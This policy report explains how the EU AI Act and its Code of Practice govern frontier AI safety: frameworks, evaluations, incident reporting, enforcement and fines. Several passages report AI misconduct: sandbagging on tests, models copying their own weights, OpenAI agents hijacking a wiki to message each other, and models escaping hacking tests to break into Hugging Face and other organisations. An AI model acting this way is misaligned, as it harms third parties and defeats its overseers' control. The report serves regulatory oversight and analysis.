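The Act contains little detail on how to do this. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that the Act names broad risks without specifying which tests would give good evidence about them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies most of the missing detail. Its Safety and Security chapter expands the four duties into ten commitments. A company that relies on the chapter to show compliance has to follow the steps below.

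### The safety framework

The provider starts by writing a safety framework, which describes how it will find, measure and limit systemic risks in its models. The framework has to include:

- the points in a model's life at which the provider will run quick tests, and why it chose them
- the risk tiers (levels of dangerous ability) with which it will compare the results, and the safeguards it needs at each tier
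- estimates of when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached
- who in the company is responsible for which part of the work
- whether outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model

A provider writing its first framework can start from the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The draft closely follows the Code's chapter.

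The provider must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the earlier example of a 69-day training run, a provider that notified the Commission on day 13 would have until day 41 to approve its framework, so a first-time provider might still be writing one well into the run. An established provider would already have a framework and would only need to update it.

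The provider reviews the framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if something such as a major incident seriously undermines it. The review covers whether the framework is still adequate and whether the provider has followed it, including every lapse since the last review.

The Code describes one way to divide responsibility for managing risk that it presumes to be adequate. A board committee oversees the work, and the heads of research or products manage the risks that their teams create. An executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors them, and an internal auditor reports to the board. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives providers a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities.

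### Tests during training

The Code lets a provider decide how often to run lighter tests on a model during training. A provider could test after every 10^25 FLOP, once a month, or whenever it gives the model a new tool. These tests can be automatic and do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the provider has to widen its assessment or begin a full one.

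The provider must always complete a full assessment before releasing a model. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still valid.

### Identifying and analysing the risks

The provider has to examine four risks for every model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to cause attacks or accidents with such materials, or makes them much more damaging.
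- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider also has to search for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Discrimination is one example of these other risks, so a provider can conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model, even though Recital 110 mentions it. The provider cannot drop any of the four risks above.

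For each risk, the provider writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to disable hospital computers. It gathers background information, tests the model, and works out how the harm could occur. Then it estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a sum in euros, but a word such as "moderate" is also enough.

The Code of Practice's provisions on harmful manipulation and on forecasting future risk tiers seem to have been difficult to apply. Both topics were on the agenda at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

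### What the Code requires of an evaluation

A full evaluation has to be accurate in its own setting, informative about conditions outside it, and repeatable by others. For example, a hacking test is inaccurate if the model saw the answers in training. Its results are a poor guide to real attacks if the target lacks the defences that real targets have.

The provider also has to draw out the model's full abilities, which the Code calls elicitation. At a minimum, the testers have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the tools it will have in real products. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks and refuses 30. The score of 40 partly reflects the refusals, which an attacker might get around. The testers should therefore use a version with as few safeguards as possible, and try further training, better prompts and more computing time. They also have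 to reduce the risk that the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

The Code lists signs that a tester is qualified, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. It treats at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers also need enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers to look for bugs that lower the model's scores.

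These standards still leave providers with choices that can change the result. Emmerson and colleagues gave 18 models 1,188 items from 19 public tests, which they grouped under the Code's four risks. They reworded each request in several ways and placed it in a simulated workplace. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item instead of its average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Taking the lowest of several scores inevitably causes some drop, and a blind check found that 17% of the sampled rewrites had not preserved the original harm. But the gap is still large enough to move a model across a provider's limit, and the Code does not specify which kind of score to use.

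### External evaluators

In addition to the provider's own tests, independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, and they must have adequate access, information, time and resources to do so. They must not depend on the provider financially or in their operations or management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions.

It is unclear how much paid work an evaluator can do for a provider before becoming financially dependent on it. The Code allows providers to "procure" evaluators, so payment alone can hardly disqualify them. A small testing company that earns most of its income from one developer is a harder case. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers an AI Office workshop on qualifications and independence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce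 large-scale risks from technology, published the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which expert reviewers judged that the AI companies' external reviewers were not truly independent.

Under one of two exceptions, the provider can do without external evaluators if it looks for them early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

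The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. The provider must also know of no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous. The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could need external testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The exception should rarely apply to the most capable new models, since they usually outscore their predecessors.

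A weakness of the exemption from external testing is that a provider could justify using it by pointing to a model that no external evaluator had tested. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can be a reference even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the version of the model most capable in relation to each risk, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. If evaluators follow the provider's rules for disclosing flaws, the provider cannot retaliate against them and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

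The Commission can also run its own tests. Its first formal requests for information, in August 2026, covered external evaluations, the subject of this part of the Code, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

The provider compares the results with the tiers in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, each tier must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The provider also needs a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.

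The provider may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The risks can still be acceptable at a higher tier if the right safeguards are in place. If the risks are unacceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The provider explains its decision in a model report to the AI Office. The report contains a detailed case for why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that case would fail. This case resembles what engineers call a safety case. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), such a case usually relies on showing that a model cannot do something dangerous or is unlikely to attempt it. The report also contains all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant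 evaluation, and any available reports by external evaluators.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Four weeks after notification and two weeks before release, whichever comes first |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval, also for updates |
| Run lighter tests | At the points set in the framework |
| Complete the full assessment | Before release, and again when something seriously undermines the case for acceptability |
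| Give the AI Office the model report | By release |
| Update the report on a leading model | At least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed |
| Give the AI Office an updated report | Five business days after approval |
| Keep the technical documentation | At least 10 years after release |

The AI Office can accept a report up to 15 business days late if it believes the provider is acting in good faith. The provider must then send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Small companies can send less detailed reports.

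The public sees much less. Providers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### Protecting the model

A stolen model runs without the safeguards on the provider's servers. The provider therefore has to decide which attackers it will protect the weights against, and then do so. These must include insiders and outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code does not require every provider to include hostile governments, but a provider that expects them to attack must include them.

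The security measures range from encrypted storage to background checks on staff. The Code also treats AI models as possible insider threats, so the provider must isolate them to make it harder for them to copy their own weights elsewhere. These security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download, because stealing it would give an attacker little.

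### An example: a model that moves up a cyber tier

Suppose that an established provider is training a model in the 69-day run from the earlier example and tests its hacking ability after every 10^25 FLOP, on days 18, 36 and 54. Its framework has three invented tiers:

| Tier | Result on 100 unpublished hacking tasks | Safeguards the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solves fewer than 50 | Standard security |
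| 2 | Solves 50 or more | Stronger protection of the weights before training continues; filters and monitoring before release |
| 3 | Also breaks into a well-defended test network | No release until outside experts have confirmed that the safeguards work |

The provider uses a safety margin of ten tasks, so it treats 40 solved tasks as tier 2. The model solves 27 tasks on day 18 and 46 on day 36, which puts it in tier 2. Without the margin, it would still be in tier 1.

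The provider now has to test the model more closely, so it gives the model better tools and several attempts at each task. The model solves 61 tasks, which puts it in tier 2 even without the margin.

The provider next decides whether training can continue. Nobody outside the company can use the model yet, so the main dangers are theft of the weights, misuse by an employee, or the model getting out of its test environment. Training can continue if the stronger protection is already in place and the provider judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, the provider should pause until both conditions are met, because the Code's rule on acceptable risk applies to development as well as release.

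The provider also has to check its framework. If it had forecast that its models would not reach tier 2 for another year, that forecast was wrong. A material change in a model's capabilities can be a reason for an early review. If the provider revises the framework, it has to include a log of the changes and get the revised version to the AI Office within five business days of approval. It does not have to add another tier, because the model has not reached tier 3.

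Because the model is clearly better at hacking than its predecessor, the provider can no longer use the "similarly safe" exception for cyber risk. If it has no evaluators yet, it should start looking immediately. A public call for evaluators that opens on day 37 and runs for 20 business days closes around day 65. If the evaluators then test the finished model for 20 business days, they will finish around day 97, four weeks after training ends.

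For each step, the provider should record:

- the scores on days 18 and 36, how it ran the tests, and how it drew out the model's abilities in the closer test
- who decided to continue or pause training, when and why
- which safeguards it added and how well they held up against attempts to break them
- how it looked for external evaluators and why it chose them

The model report then has to compare the risk with and without safeguards. The provider can no longer argue that the model is incapable of serious hacking, so its case depends on the safeguards. The report should name developments that would undermine this case, such as a widely shared method of bypassing the filters.

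The Code does not require the provider to tell the AI Office about the day-36 result immediately. Unless the provider revises its framework or the Office asks, the Office may first learn of the result from the model report, about two months later.

### Reporting serious incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, not from the incident itself:

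| Harm | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider reports an incident if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model was involved, even indirectly. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. It keeps the records for at least five years. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025,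 according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

Two OpenAI incidents in 2026 exposed gaps in these rules. In the spring, its AI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to each other. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so none of the four deadlines clearly applied. That leaves the Act's general standard of "without undue delay", and the Commission would not say when it received the report. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, which shows that a reporting deadline achieves little when the provider does not notice the incident.

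In the other incident, in July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal hacking test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. One difficulty, according to TNW, is that the Act's duties concern models on the market, while the model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never released. Signatories to the Code, however, agree to report incidents throughout a model's life, including development. It is doubtful whether that commitment covers a model that the company never intends to sell.

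### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not yet affect them. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta decided not to sign any of the Code, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

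A company that does not sign the Code of Practice still has all four duties. Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, it has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The safest approach is probably to show an equivalent for each of the Code's commitments. In *The GPAI Code of Practice*, the European think tank interface says that companies relying on alternative means may face closer scrutiny.

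Article 55 gives a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Signing the code of practice does not create this presumption, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes one.

### How company practice compares

No study from 2026 appears to have graded companies' frameworks and model reports directly against the Code. Outsiders would struggle to do so because companies send the full documents only to the AI Office. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies for it, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table shows two of the index's grades for each company, along with the company's position on the Code and its score from Emmerson and colleagues, where 100 is safest.

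| Company | Position on the Code | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Model safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | B− | C+ | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | C+ | 67.5 |
| Google (DeepMind) | Signed | C | C+ | 50.9 |
| Meta | Did not sign | C− | D+ | 33.9 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | D | D− | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | Not on the list | D− | F | 59.3 |
| Alibaba | Not on the list | D− | F | 48.3 |
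| DeepSeek | Not on the list | F | F | 31.6 |
| Mistral | Signed | F | F | 17.9 |

Whether a company signed the safety chapter is a poor guide to its practice. Meta did not sign, but its framework earned a better grade than those of xAI and Mistral, which did. A good framework does not guarantee a well-behaved model either, since xAI's models scored higher than Google's. The model scores depend heavily on which tests the researchers chose and how they combined them, so small differences mean little.

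Mistral's position looks worst, because it signed the Code and the Institute still recommends that it publish a full framework. This does not prove a breach, because the Code requires at most a published summary and the transitional period may still cover Mistral's older models.

The Institute found that even the fuller frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. Its 2025 edition had judged company practice to be below the Code's standard. In July 2026, OpenAI gave its own account of how its work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but a company's description of itself is weak evidence.

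Signing seems to make almost no difference to public documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gave signatories' models an average transparency score of 27.6, compared with 26.3 for other models. Signatories explained the use of their models better but disclosed less about training data and computing. *MÖVE* attributes this to more of the other companies' models being downloadable, which requires more documentation.

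### Self-assessment and its critics

Under the Code, the company that wants to sell a model also sets the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says the original case for letting companies lead was reasonable, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace. A developer can also test a model every few days during training, which a small public office could not do for every company.

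Critics object mainly to companies setting their own standards. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that nobody holds providers accountable for how they define "safe", which test they use to settle a question and when they stop testing. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism is somewhat too strong for signatories, which have to justify their tiers and keep records of key decisions for the AI Office. But the public normally sees neither the full justification nor the records.

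The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who also helped write the Code, describes the effectiveness of company frameworks as uncertain. Unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, these frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, and there are no standardised external audits.

Competition makes self-assessment harder to trust. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach danger limits, and that some made their promises depend on what competitors do. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go further if a rival has already released something unsafe. A company could use one to accept a risk it would otherwise have rejected. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories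 to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

The companies' expertise is a good reason to let them run the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should bear. The AI Office could limit their discretion over risk while leaving the testing to them, for example by publishing minimum tiers for the four compulsory risks.

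## What the Commission can demand, and its first cases

Companies that follow the Code test their own models and judge the results, so the Commission needs some way to check their work. The AI Act lets it request information from providers of general-purpose models, test their models, order them to change or withdraw a model, and fine them.

Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on what companies offered. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview had not yet led to access. A Commission spokesperson would not tell reporters whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos Preview. A provider that refuses a formal request now risks a fine.

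### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For the model that moved up a cyber tier in the earlier example, this could include the test results from day 36 and the record of who decided to continue training.

The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It sets no fixed length for the deadline. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request, and the scientific panel can ask the Commission to send one.

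The Commission can also learn of possible breaches through complaints and whistleblowers. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The AI Office's enforcement tools also include a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with a provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowing is particularly important for training, because employees are often the only people who know what happened during a run.

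### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the board of member-state representatives. *Article 92* allows it to do this to check compliance when an Article 91 request for information has not produced enough. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after the scientific panel has sent a qualified alert. This second ground applies only to models with systemic risk, but it does not require an earlier request for information.

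Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface (API) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure and goes much further. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

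The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model responds and how many requests it can handle. Without these, a provider could formally comply but make a test of thousands of tasks take months. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do, because a provider could use the logs to see which weaknesses the testers were looking for and train the model to do well on the same tasks.

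The Commission can have outside experts carry out the evaluation. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, choose other experts through an open call, or hire them under the EU's procurement rules. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban could exclude many of the people who know how to test leading models, since they learned it by working for the developers. The provider can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection clearly proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

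These powers do not include searching a developer's offices. Mondaq describes inspections and staff interviews as powers over AI systems, such as a chatbot a company builds on its own model. For the model itself, the Commission depends on what the provider hands over. An evaluation can show what a finished model can do, but it is a poor way to check whether the provider reported its training compute correctly.

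### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure, although a provider that ignores the request can be fined, so in effect these are orders:

- The provider must take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties for models and the rule on appointing an EU representative.
- The provider must reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU.
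- The provider must restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The first item does not include Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. To enforce those duties, the Commission has to use the other two kinds of measure or impose a fine. It can demand better safeguards only after an evaluation, which takes time and staff.

Withdrawal stops the supply of a model, while recall is meant to bring back what customers already have. If a model runs on the provider's own servers, both mean switching off access in the EU. A recall would achieve very little for downloadable weights, because copies would remain on other people's computers.

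A provider can avoid an order by offering, during a structured dialogue, to take measures that reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks the commitments, if the information behind the decision was wrong, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. This may be the Commission's most powerful tool against a dangerous release, but a provider might challenge it in court because Article 93 contains no power to order interim measures. The implementing regulation is meant to set procedures for powers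 that the Act already grants.

### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties under the Act. It can also fine a provider for failing to answer a request for information, giving a misleading answer, withholding access to a model, or ignoring an order. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher.

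For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

That is more than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €600 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit applies, and it can be much more than 3% of a company's turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it.

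Press reports often give a maximum fine of 7% of turnover, but that maximum applies to banned practices such as social scoring. The Indian Express, for instance, described the duties for the most advanced models and then gave a range of fines from 1.5% to 7%. The 1.5% figure is also wrong, as Mondaq gives 1% for the smallest category.

| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher | For a company with €20 billion turnover |
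|---|---|---|
| Banned AI practices | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 billion |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
| Misleading information to national authorities about AI systems | €7.5 million or 1% | €200 million |

The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also consider any commitments the provider has made, including those in a code of practice.

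Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. It can see the Commission's file only at this stage. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and experts it names can normally read the complete file. The provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

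The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if it was continuous. Any investigative step, such as a request for information, starts the five years again, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. If a breach ended on 1 October 2026 and the Commission sent a request about it on 1 March 2028, the Commission would have until 1 March 2033 to impose a fine, and further steps could extend that to 1 October 2036. Providers may therefore want to keep records of their training decisions for about ten years, as the Code requires for technical documentation.

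### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests within four weeks of gaining the power to do so. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August 2026 that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must therefore be too late. The Commission does not appear to have published the exact date.

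The Commission sent two sets of requests, one of which concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described this set. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give external evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

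The other set concerned copyright and transparency. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some reports give 30 as the total for both sets. Probably far fewer developers had to answer the safety questions, because few companies have such advanced models.

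The Commission did not name any recipients at first. In early September, it confirmed that it was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the cybersecurity risks of their models, but did not confirm that either had received a formal request, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. On 9 October, Virkkunen told European news agencies that the Commission had demanded information from both companies and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports.

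### Models that got out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. In OpenAI's July escape, which ended in the break-in at Hugging Face, two models produced more than 700 agents that worked together on the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic's models did not have to escape, because a testing partner had incorrectly set up the simulation they were supposed to be in and left them connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Anthropic at first reported break-ins at three organisations.

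Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. That is a good sign for incident reporting, although it does not show that the reports were complete. At the scientific panel's special meeting on 9 October, Virkkunen described cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico. Some of the affected organisations were in Europe.

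The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents. According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that these questions had gone out "last Friday", which was 6 November. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, places them in October. Virkkunen's date is more reliable for the formal questions because she is in charge of the subject and spoke on the record. Bloomberg's sources may have meant an earlier, less formal contact.

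The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as required, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, so the August questions about monitoring may matter more than the November ones.

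The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So as of early December 2026, the Commission has used only requests for information, the mildest of its four powers, in these cases.

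### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The planned cases depend on how far the Act's exemptions for research and development extend, which no court has decided. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

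Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to a model still in testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave a different reading. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The Act's wording supports the lawyers. The exemption ends when a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service, and a developer whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. An accidental escape also hardly fits the exception for real-world testing, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The official's reading better fits the purpose of the exemption, because lawmakers wanted to protect research that stays in the laboratory.

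The two readings have different consequences for the oversight of training:

- **The lawyers' reading:** The AI Office has no authority over a training run until the developer releases the model, and never gains any over a model that the developer keeps to itself. It could still examine records of the training after release. The rule that providers must notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the compute threshold would be hard to explain, because that moment often comes before training starts.
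- **The official's reading:** The Office can step in after an escape that affects the EU market. Ordinary training and testing remain outside its authority, however dangerous the model, so it could act only once something had gone wrong.

Bloomberg's sources also mention the argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this to some extent, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the *development* of their models as well as from their sale and use. If a court accepted the argument, the Office could examine how a company contains its models during training, without waiting for one to escape. But the Article 55 duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and an unreleased research model may not meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

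The outcome may depend on which models the companies were testing. The European Commission regards all stages of a model's development as the same model. If one of the Claude models in the tests was already on the EU market, or came from the same pre-training run as a model that was, the tests did not take place before marketing, so Article 2(8) would not protect Anthropic. OpenAI is probably in a stronger position because it never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

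Both companies signed the Code of Practice, in which they agreed to manage risks during development. But the Commission can fine them only for breaching the Act, and signing the voluntary Code does not widen the Act's scope. OpenAI could also argue that Article 101 does not cover the Hugging Face incident, which happened in July, before the Commission had the power to impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that inadequate risk assessment continued into August or later.

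### Staff, pace and US objections

In late July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Virkkunen had earlier told Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 members, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). If the safety staff were split equally among the 12 developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list of the largest models, each developer would get about three people.

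The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 joined the compliance and safety teams, and both teams worked only on general-purpose models, the total would be 110. The 60 members of the scientific panel can help with evaluations, but they are outside experts with other jobs.

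Critics also find the Commission slow. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said in July that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face incident with "silence". Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission's leaders in a letter to use the new powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate its few enforcement staff on the developers of the most capable models, and to investigate biological and loss-of-control risks before a major incident forced it to.

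The record so far partly supports the critics. The Commission sent its first requests quickly, and its safety questions focused on the most advanced developers. However, it waited until November to send detailed questions about incidents it had known of since July. Some of the delay may be justified, because the Commission has to be able to defend any decision in court, and the research exemption makes these cases unusually risky. Those reasons do less to explain why it needed three months to ask how many incidents there had been.

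The US government is likely to object if the Commission goes further. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. The Commission can answer that it also sent binding requests to Chinese companies, and Virkkunen pointed out in Lisbon that several US states were investigating too. But the first two companies to face proceedings would both be American, and a fine near the 3% limit could cause a trade dispute.

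## The 2023 US order: reports during training

The 2023 US order's reporting duties began before training, so they clearly covered models still in testing. Lawyers can dispute whether the AI Act covers such models. Section 4.2 of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to obtain reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. Companies had to report on an ongoing basis, whether or not they meant to sell the model.

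### What companies had to report

Developers had to tell the government about:

- current and planned training, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and how the company guarded them
- the results of relevant red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives

The two security items cover different dangers. An intruder could tamper with a training run to plant a hidden flaw in the model, or copy the weights and obtain the model itself. Ownership and possession of the weights can also differ, for instance when a developer stores them in a cloud company's data centre.

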